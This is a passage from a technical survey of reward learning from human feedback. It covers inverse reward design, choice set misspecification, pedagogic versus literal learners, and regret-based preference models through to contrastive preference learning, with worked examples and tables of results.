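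Behaviour can be informative even when nobody meant it as feedback. If a carpet is spotless in a room where people have lived for years, they have probably been walking round it. In the rug world, the learner infers as much from such a state as from a correction or an instruction. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment against the trajectory the person had expected, rather than as a numerical score, because experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations.

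### Reward functions as evidence

It may seem odd to treat a hand-written reward function as something to interpret. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that it is only an observation about what the designer wants, because designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. Call the reward function they wrote the proxy $\tilde{r}$, and let $\tilde{M}$ be the environment they had in mind. The designer is noisily good at choosing proxies that work there:

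$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M})$ is how a robot with that proxy behaves in that environment. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and gives no thought to lava. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour on those maps, so the proxy is no evidence about that weight, whatever number it happens to contain. A robot that knows this should be uncertain about lava and confident about grass.

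Computing the formula exactly is hard because the learner would have to plan with every proxy the designer might have written. In one approximation, the learner works out how a robot given the actual proxy would behave in the training environment, then runs ordinary IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. β is larger when the learner trusts the designer more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. Their robot planned for the worst case among the reward functions that remained plausible. It largely avoided the lava, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally drove into it. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only a 50-number sensor reading for each square. All methods did worse when the designer based the proxy on a terrain classifier's output,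 because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers point out a drawback of worst-case planning, which is that the robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The tests also involved no human designers, and the simulated designer made only the kind of mistakes that the formula allows for.

Two follow-ups reduce what the designer has to do. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, so they don't have to find a single one that works in all of them. The learner treats these proxies as independent evidence about one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the set of possible true rewards to differ from the set of proxies, so the designer can want something they had no way to write down.

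### Combining feedback, and choosing which kind to ask for

Because every type of feedback now has a likelihood, a learner can combine different types by multiplying their likelihoods, and each type can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues show this with a simulated robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The designer's proxy reward works in two training environments, but many other weightings fit it equally well, and some of them bring the arm too close to the person in new environments. After the learner also receives one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining weighting produces the right movement in all four environments tested.

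The natural rule for choosing which kind of feedback to ask for is to pick the one the learner expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Jeon and colleagues tried a version of this rule with demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds, averaging over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were better to ask for at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Earlier projects on Atari games and robot motion had used the same order, chosen by hand.

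Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that the most informative type of feedback depends on how much of it there is. With only five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most and emergency stops least. They prove that with unlimited feedback from a perfectly rational person, comparisons narrow it down strictly more than the other types. A demonstration shows that one trajectory beats all the others from the same starting point, but not how two bad trajectories compare, whereas comparisons can eventually rank every trajectory. Comparisons aren't the best choice for every task, though. In one of the lava environments, emergency stops beat comparisons when the queries were random, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ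 in how much lava they touch.

They also prove that one environment may not be enough, however much feedback the person gives there. If no available trajectory trades one feature against another, the person's choices cannot reveal the features' relative weights. Their algorithm first picks environments with different trade-offs and then picks feedback within them. In a simple grid world, it learned rewards that worked perfectly in layouts it had never seen, while the same amount of feedback from random environments left clear errors.

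When several types of feedback are available, the person's choice among them, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is also evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot is heading for lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. If every available correction would still take the robot through lava, switching it off is the best choice, and a learner that takes the rejected corrections into account can be more confident that lava is bad. If the person corrects the path when they could have switched the robot off, reaching the goal must matter to them. In simulation, learners that used this evidence ended up with better policies, and their advantage was larger when the simulated person chose between types more carefully. When the simulated person chose the type at random, a learner that treated the choice as evidence did considerably worse. Real people might well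 choose for reasons unrelated to what they want the robot to do, such as using the off switch because it is closest.

### When the assumed options are wrong

The recipe depends on the modeller specifying the right choice set, which nobody observes for most types of feedback. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. If the learner's choice set includes the cheaper packet, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

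If the person does something outside the choice set the learner assumed, the learner can tell that its model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where it can't. They classify these by whether the best option overall was open to the person (A) or existed only in the learner's assumed set (B). They also classify them by whether the assumed set was too small (1), too large (2), or partly overlapping with the real one (3). B1 is impossible because an assumed set that is too small contains only options the person had.

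They tested each class in four grid worlds with lava, a goal worth 2 points and a weight on each step taken. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their real choice set. Regret here is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct choice set, so it is negative when the robot performed better.

| Class | Best option open to the person? | Learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
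|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

A1 and A2 are symmetric because, in both classes, the person would give the same demonstration from either set. Swapping the real and assumed sets therefore turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the average over all such pairs is exactly zero. The learner tends to be overconfident when the assumed set is too small and underconfident when it is too large.

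B3 is far worse than the others because it is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst of the options the learner assumes the person had. In one case, the simulated person had two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed that several shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route with as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth.

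A simpler version shows how this happens. Suppose a person either dislikes lava (each square is worth −1) or likes it (+1), with equal prior probability and β = 1. The only two routes cross 5 and 6 squares of lava, and the person takes the one with 5.

| Routes the learner assumes (squares of lava) | Learner's probability that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5, 6 (correct) | 73% |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1% |
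| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 5% |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 | 67% |

The clean routes make the person seem to like lava. Adding worse routes to the set counteracts this, since someone who liked lava would have taken the route with 10.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The case for avoiding B3 is reasonably good, although a few very bad cases (the worst had a regret of 24.7) account for much of the average regret of 2.059, and the median was zero in every class. The evidence that a large set helps is weak, because the benefit in A2 was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials. A large set can also do harm. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The learner also considered a route that avoided lava by never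 going to the goal, and with that one extra route in its assumed set, the regret was 0.666.

Apart from this test, the researchers drew the choice sets at random, so the averages don't show how often each error would occur with real people. Separately, when a large choice set contains many nearly identical options, the Boltzmann formula gives them too much weight as a group.

### Doing a task and teaching it

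People who know that a machine is learning from them may change what they do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016, model a demonstrator who picks trajectories for what an observer will conclude from them:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid r) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(r \mid \xi)^{\alpha}$$

Here α sets how hard the demonstrator tries, and the observer is an ordinary IRL learner, which models the demonstrator as just doing the task. The examples 2, 18 and 202 are better for teaching even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, though all of them are even.

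In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. On the trials that could distinguish the two groups, people who were showing took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could either be safe or make people lose 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task went straight to the goal. People who were showing made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from the showing demonstrations than from the others, even though it did not account for teaching.

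Should the learner take teaching into account? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of people and two kinds of learners. A *literal* human pursues the reward, and a literal learner assumes that people do so. A *pedagogic* human acts to inform a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes that people do that. (Many papers call such a learner "pragmatic".)

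Their example is a robot that watches someone cross a park to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Grass and pavement are equally quick. If grass is allowed, a literal human uses each half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, and if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it puts the probability at zero. If the person was actually literal, the second robot's certainty is unjustified, because a literal human takes the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed.

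Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write $U_{PL}$ for the payoff that a pedagogic human and a literal learner share, and likewise for the other pairs, with the human always first. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

With a pedagogic human, a pedagogic learner does at least as well as a literal one, because it is by definition the best response to that human. With a literal learner, pedagogic humans do at least as well as literal humans, because otherwise their teaching would be pointless. With a literal human, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that human. It follows that a learner that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one does at least as well as a learner that makes the opposite mistake. The proof assumes that real people match one of the two models.

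The researchers then ran both learners on the data from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic learner was also slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal learner on the teachers' demonstrations. This was unexpected, because its model of teachers came from cognitive science and the researchers had used parameters chosen to match those demonstrations.

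Part of the explanation is that some people who are asked to teach don't. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal learner at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

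Giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic actions, did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards. There are two possible rewards, A and B. One behaviour occurs only under A, one only under B, and a third under both. Of nine observations, three come from A and six from B, and the ambiguous behaviour makes up a third of each group. Model 1 gets these frequencies exactly right, so with even prior odds the ambiguous behaviour leaves it undecided. Model 2 wrongly makes the ambiguous behaviour twice as likely under B as under A, so it leans towards B, which is the right answer in two of the three ambiguous cases. Model 1 makes the observed behaviour four times as probable, yet model 2 assigns a higher probability to the true rewards, because its mistake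 happens to offset a prior that understates how common B is in the data. Inference depends only on the ratios between a behaviour's probabilities under different rewards, and fitting a model to behaviour does not specifically target those ratios. This is a problem for choosing a behaviour model by how well it predicts people.

### The case for reading signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pedagogic learners on the ground that literal ones can leave people powerless. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and a literal person who wants the tall shape would do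 it half the time, so if $b$ is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, a literal robot updates to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have added a block at the side. The robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does with that block. A higher β doesn't help, because the side block is a perfectly rational move for both shapes.

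A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear, without losing anything, by placing a block on top. It therefore takes a block at the side as a definite signal for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when people can signal unambiguously without losing anything, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy for both players and takes little computation. The proof applies to people who are almost perfectly rational and anticipate how the robot will interpret them.

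They argue that even when that model of people is wrong, the robot at least responds to what the person does. Their example allows a rough estimate of the price. With a prior of 20% for the wide shape, and assuming that prior matches how often people want it, the team builds the right shape this often:

| | Person signals | Person does not signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pedagogic robot | 100% | 60% |

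The pedagogic robot is the better choice here if more than half of people signal. The ranking is the one Milli and Dragan proved, so the two papers are consistent. They differ on which risk matters more, and that depends on how people behave with a particular robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their robot only in simulation.

Another solution, which Milli and Dragan suggest, is to keep the learner simple and make it easier to teach. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) takes a similar approach to comparisons. Usually the learner picks two trajectories and asks which is better. Since it doesn't know the answer in advance, it can't expect to gain more than one bit per question, equivalent to halving the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that eliminates three quarters of them. The learner still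 interprets the pair literally, as one trajectory being better than the other.

In simulation, the learner needed about 1.6 rounds per reward feature when it chose the questions and 0.8 when an ideal teacher chose the pairs. But the teacher has to know what the learner already believes. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, the learner needed 1.1 rounds per feature. It needed about 0.95 when it began each teacher's turn by showing them a pair it had chosen to correct their beliefs about what it knew.

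Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, alternating with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. The corrective pairs slightly improved what the robot finally learned, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no such pairs and by 0.24 compared with pairs that only summarised its beliefs. In some rounds the robot chose the questions, but the paper contains no analysis of those rounds, so the evidence that teachers can halve the number of rounds comes only from simulated teachers.

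## When people compare two pieces of behaviour, do they judge the outcome or the decisions?

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in value between two pieces of behaviour into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, but it doesn't define value. In robotics and games, people usually compare short clips, or segments, because long recordings are hard to judge. A segment often starts in the middle of a task and stops before the end. A person could judge it by the rewards collected along the way, by the situation it leads to, or by the quality of the decisions in it.

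Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that only the rewards along the way count. The sum of the rewards within a segment is its *partial return*, and under this model a person prefers segment $\xi_1$ to segment $\xi_2$ with probability

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\xi_1} r_t - \sum_{\xi_2} r_t\right)$$

where the scale of the rewards again takes the place of β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look further than this. They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones:

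$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\big)$$

Here $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ are the state value, action value and advantage for someone who acts optimally from then on. If chance plays no part, the terms for the states in the middle cancel, and regret becomes the value of the starting state minus what the segment delivered:

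$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_\xi r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, from the same place, it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under the partial return model a person is equally likely to prefer either. The starting state has a value of −10. The steps towards the goal end in a state with a value of −8, so their regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The steps away end in a state with a value of −12, so their regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Under the regret model, the person prefers the clip that approaches the goal with probability σ(4), or about 0.98.

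The clearly worse clip can also have the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. If a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1, the first car has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing yet. However, its regret is 100, while the second car's regret is zero because a scrape was the best it could do.

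Regret also leaves out luck. $Q^*$ is an average over everything that might happen after an action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. People may sometimes judge how things turned out instead. For those cases, Knox and colleagues suggest using the version of regret defined for environments without chance, which counts good and bad luck along with the values of the start and end states.

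The models make the same prediction when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Both segments then have the same starting value and end in states with zero value, so only their rewards differ.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues imagine that people follow one of these models, and that a learner knows which one and has unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length. The learner can also infer the discount factor. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true one, and they prove that the regret model is identifiable.

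The proof relies on regret never being negative, and being zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The answers determine a ranking of all the segments, and those at the top have zero regret. Together, these top segments contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to specify the optimal policies. Any other reward function that produces the same answers must have the same top segments, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not people make mistakes, as long as they choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time.

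For partial return, the same researchers found three ways in which the proof's conclusion can fail.

Suppose there is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 or wins some amount $w$ with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking on average if $w$ is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always prefers the higher partial return, without noise, ranks the clip of a win above the safe clip and the safe clip above the clip of a loss. Their answers therefore can't show whether to gamble, however many are collected. Under the regret model, the clips of a win and a loss tie because they show the same decision. Both rank above the safe clip when $w$ is 11 and below it when $w$ is 9.

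Noise helps partial return only slightly here. The frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a gap, but mistakes are rare. With β = 1, a person would wrongly prefer the safe clip to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons when $w$ is 11, and once in 8,100 when it is 9.

The problem arises even when nothing is random. Suppose a shortcut takes one step and loses 10 points, while the ordinary route takes two steps. The ordinary route is better if each of its steps loses 4 points, and worse if each loses 6. In both cases, a person who judges one-step clips by partial return prefers a step of the ordinary route to the shortcut.

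Adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long segments by the same amount, so people's answers don't change. But if a task can end at different times, the best policy can change completely. If we add 2 to a reward of −1 per step, the robot earns 1 point per step, and its best plan is never to reach the goal. This failure can occur even when people's answers are imperfect. Knox and colleagues found that partial return performed catastrophically in their grid worlds until they added a workaround. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every run of a task to have the same length.

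**One-step segments with an unknown discount factor.** Discounting starts with the second step, so it doesn't affect the partial return of a single step. In the earlier choice between a biscuit worth 1 now and a meal worth 2 in two steps, waiting is right if γ is 0.9 and wrong if it is 0.5, but a one-step clip of someone waiting has a partial return of 0 in both cases. Regret does depend on γ. Eating the biscuit has a regret of 0.62 when γ is 0.9, and waiting has a regret of 0.5 when γ is 0.5, so a person who judges by regret would prefer waiting in the first case and the biscuit in the second.

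These results concern what could be learned from people's answers if people followed the model. They are a reason to hope that people judge by regret, but not evidence that people do.

### The delivery van experiment

To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock takes off 1. The researchers recruited people online, taught them the rules through instructions and practice games, and described the points as dollars that the van should earn. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

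They measured each model's fit by its average loss on answers it had not been fitted to. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer.

| Model | Test loss | Equivalent average probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is a geometric mean calculated from the loss. Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. Part of the reason is that people could answer "same", and no model of this kind can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

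A second analysis tested more directly whether people consider more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The values of the starting and final states therefore affect people's answers in a way that no formula based on partial return alone can explain.

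The researchers then learned a reward function from the answers under each model, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy with the true rewards. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's were almost always slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often, and the difference was statistically significant except for the smallest sets. If anything, the comparison favoured the partial return model, because the researchers had collected some of the data only to help it. Without those data, its policies were worse than moving at random.

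The study's main limitation is that it covers one small task whose reward function the experimenters had taught to everyone. This was necessary for scoring the policies, but people who have just practised earning money with a van may think more about where it is heading than people seeing a clip for the first time. However, the researchers had made the best route hard to find from most squares, so people probably couldn't always recognise optimal actions, and the regret model still did well. They suspect that whether people judge outcomes or decisions depends on the instructions and the interface. If so, designers might be able to train people to follow a chosen model.

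The regret model is also harder to use because, as in IRL, the learner has to solve the planning problem for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a collection of policies in advance and estimating the optimal values from the best of them. That worked for a reward function with six features, but they expect this approach to be difficult in complex tasks.

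### How well will the machine drive?

The regret formula scores an action by what would happen if every later decision were perfect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, object that trained machines seldom perform perfectly. In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, so that road has the lower regret. If people therefore prefer clips of the cliff road, a mediocre driver that learns from their answers may take it and drive off the cliff.

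They propose that people judge actions by what they expect this particular machine to do next. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that the person believes the machine will follow. The *belief-based* model is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{\xi_1}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\xi_2}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

which is the regret model with $\pi_b$ in place of the optimal policy. Say the cliff road saves 10 minutes and a fall is as bad as losing 1,000. Someone who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. Someone who expects the car to fall 2% of the time puts the average cost of falls at 20 minutes and prefers the inland road.

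What should the people giving feedback believe? For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is one that leads to answers from which the machine learns the best policy it can learn from those pairs of clips. If the machine could learn any policy and had unlimited, noiseless answers, people should assume perfect behaviour. Otherwise they may need to assume something worse. Suppose a person's estimate of $Q$ is wrong by δ for one action in one state. The expected return $J$ of the policy learned from that person's answers then satisfies

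$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point makes the machine lose at most 10 points. This is the worst case, in which the machine spends all its time in the state that the person misjudged. It loses much less if it rarely visits that state. The proof assumes one-step clips, perfectly consistent answers and a policy that stores a separate action for every state, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks.

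The idea was tested in a simulated grid with two cliff squares near the goal. The machine took a random action some fraction of the time, and the simulated person's assumption about that fraction could be wrong. This table gives the average return of the learned policies.

| Randomness the person assumes | Machine 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the regret model) | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
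| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result for three of the four machines. But the table is less damaging to the regret model than the cliff example suggests. In this grid, assuming that the machine was perfect was never more than 1.1 points worse than the best alternative, whereas assuming that a perfect machine was clumsy made the result at least 4.4 points worse.

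Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's expectations affect their answers. Before comparing clips of a simulated self-driving car, some participants watched a video in which the car drove well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. Each pair showed a faster manoeuvre, such as overtaking a slow car, and a more cautious one. The analysis covered 46 people per group.

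People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the control group did not differ significantly from either of the others, and the analysis used only answers that participants had marked as extremely confident. The crash video may have worked partly by making people more worried about accidents in general, but people who had seen it also made more critical comments when asked what the car needed to learn. The study gives some evidence that expectations matter, but it did not test whether the belief-based formula fits people's answers better than the regret formula.

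In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also doubt that people know what optimal behaviour looks like. In their model, a person adds the rewards in the clip to a rough guess at how well the machine would do if it carried on behaving the same way. Unlike regret, this score doesn't account for how good the starting position was.

Two golf clips, each one stroke long, illustrate the difference. The first shows a perfect escape from a bunker, which moves the ball from a position worth −4 to one worth −3. The second shows a poor shot from the fairway, which moves the ball from a position worth −3 to one worth −2.5. We assume that the golfer plays well afterwards, so both models use the same values.

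| What the person scores | Bunker escape | Fairway shot | Chance of preferring the bunker escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Partial return plus expected future | −4 | −3.5 | 38% |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | 0 | −0.5 | 62% |

Someone who cares about where the ball ends up prefers the fairway shot, while someone who cares about the quality of the decision prefers the bunker escape. Comparing clips that start from different positions is therefore a good way to find out whether people judge the outcome or the decision.

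In the model of Assmus and colleagues, the person's guess about the future matters less when clips are long, because discounting shrinks any error in that guess. But for the same total viewing time, longer clips mean fewer comparisons and a noisier estimate. In simulated robot tasks, clips of intermediate length often worked best, and the best length grew with the amount of feedback available. Programs generated all the preferences in these experiments, so the experiments don't show whether people judge clips this way.

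### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step for each piece of behaviour, then pass the difference between the two totals through the logistic function. A learner that assumes partial return fits those numbers to people's answers and treats them as rewards. If the answers came from regret, the best-fitting numbers are the optimal advantages $A^*$.

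In the task that deducts 1 point per step, the learner would then assign 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away, since a step away wastes one move and takes another to undo. A machine trained on these values still heads for the goal, even though they aren't the true rewards. No action has an advantage above 0, so no plan can total more than 0, and a machine gets 0 by taking the best action each time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward function, whatever the discount factor.

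Training can even be faster with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. An advantage shows immediately whether a step was good, whereas with the true rewards a machine has to find out which steps lead to the goal sooner. In simulations, a standard training method needed fewer attempts when it used the learned advantages.

Comparisons between equally long clips can't fix the zero point. Adding 1.5 to every number in the example gives 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. These numbers fit the answers just as well, but the machine now gains a point each time it goes back and forth, so it will never finish. A machine that uses the numbers directly, by taking the action with the highest number in each state, avoids this problem because adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest number.

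Knox and colleagues predicted that the effect depends on loops, which are paths that return to the same state. If the best loop has a positive total, the machine will avoid ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to end the task, even when it should keep going. They compared the two ways of using the numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched their prediction.

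A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with the reward for the extra steps fixed at 0. Comparing these with ordinary clips gives the learned numbers a common zero. In the simulations, this brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way, so the researchers warn against simply trusting partial return.

Learning advantages has another drawback if the aim is to learn what someone wants, because an advantage describes which actions are good in a particular environment. If someone builds a wall across the route to the goal, the true reward function still gives −1 for each step, and the machine can use it to plan a way round. But a machine that follows the learned advantages would still walk into the wall.

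The same researchers use this argument to reinterpret how chatbots are trained. Developers commonly treat each answer as a complete task and train the model to give the answer with the highest score, as if the discount factor γ were 0. If the score is a reward, this is odd, because a conversation has many turns. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later. If people take the rest of the conversation into account when they compare answers, the score is an advantage, and choosing the answer with the highest score is right for any γ. The program is the same under both interpretations, so its success doesn't show which one is correct.

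### Skipping the reward function

If people's answers are about advantages, a learner might as well look for a good policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with maximal causal entropy, under which people want both reward and variety. In that framework, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

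Substituting this into the regret model, with discounting, gives a probability of preference that depends only on the policy:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\left(\alpha\left[\sum_{\xi_1} \gamma^t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\xi_2} \gamma^t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\right]\right)$$

When α and γ are both 1, the odds that a person prefers one clip to another equal the ratio of the probabilities that the ideal policy would choose each clip's actions. If the ideal policy steps towards the goal 90% of the time and away 10% of the time, the odds that a person prefers two steps towards the goal to two steps away are 0.81 to 0.01, or 81 to 1.

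The learner adjusts a policy until this formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It needs no reward function and no trial and error in the environment. The missing zero point is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change that sum. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model. They also show that DPO is a special case in which each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same state.

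With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the formula. This change favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, with clips of 64 steps. It was compared mainly with a method that first learned a reward function and then trained a policy on it. When the robots received numerical descriptions of their surroundings and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two methods did about equally well, except when every clip was compared with every other. Contrastive preference learning then did better on four tasks and tied on a fifth. It also trained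 about 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a program generated all the preferences from estimated regret, so the experiment tests the algorithm and not the model of human behaviour.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human answers for each of four simulated walking and hopping tasks. The contrastive method scored clearly higher than the method that learned a reward first on one task (109 against 89), clearly lower on another (48 against 72), and came first or second on the other two. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did worse on that task because one person had labelled those clips using rules decided in advance. That is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on people judging by regret. The method also assumes that the learner knows the person's discount factor, and it produces only a policy, which can't be used to work out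 what to do in a changed environment.

The regret model has gained acceptance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models and uses contrastive preference learning for the regret model.

### Regret in language models

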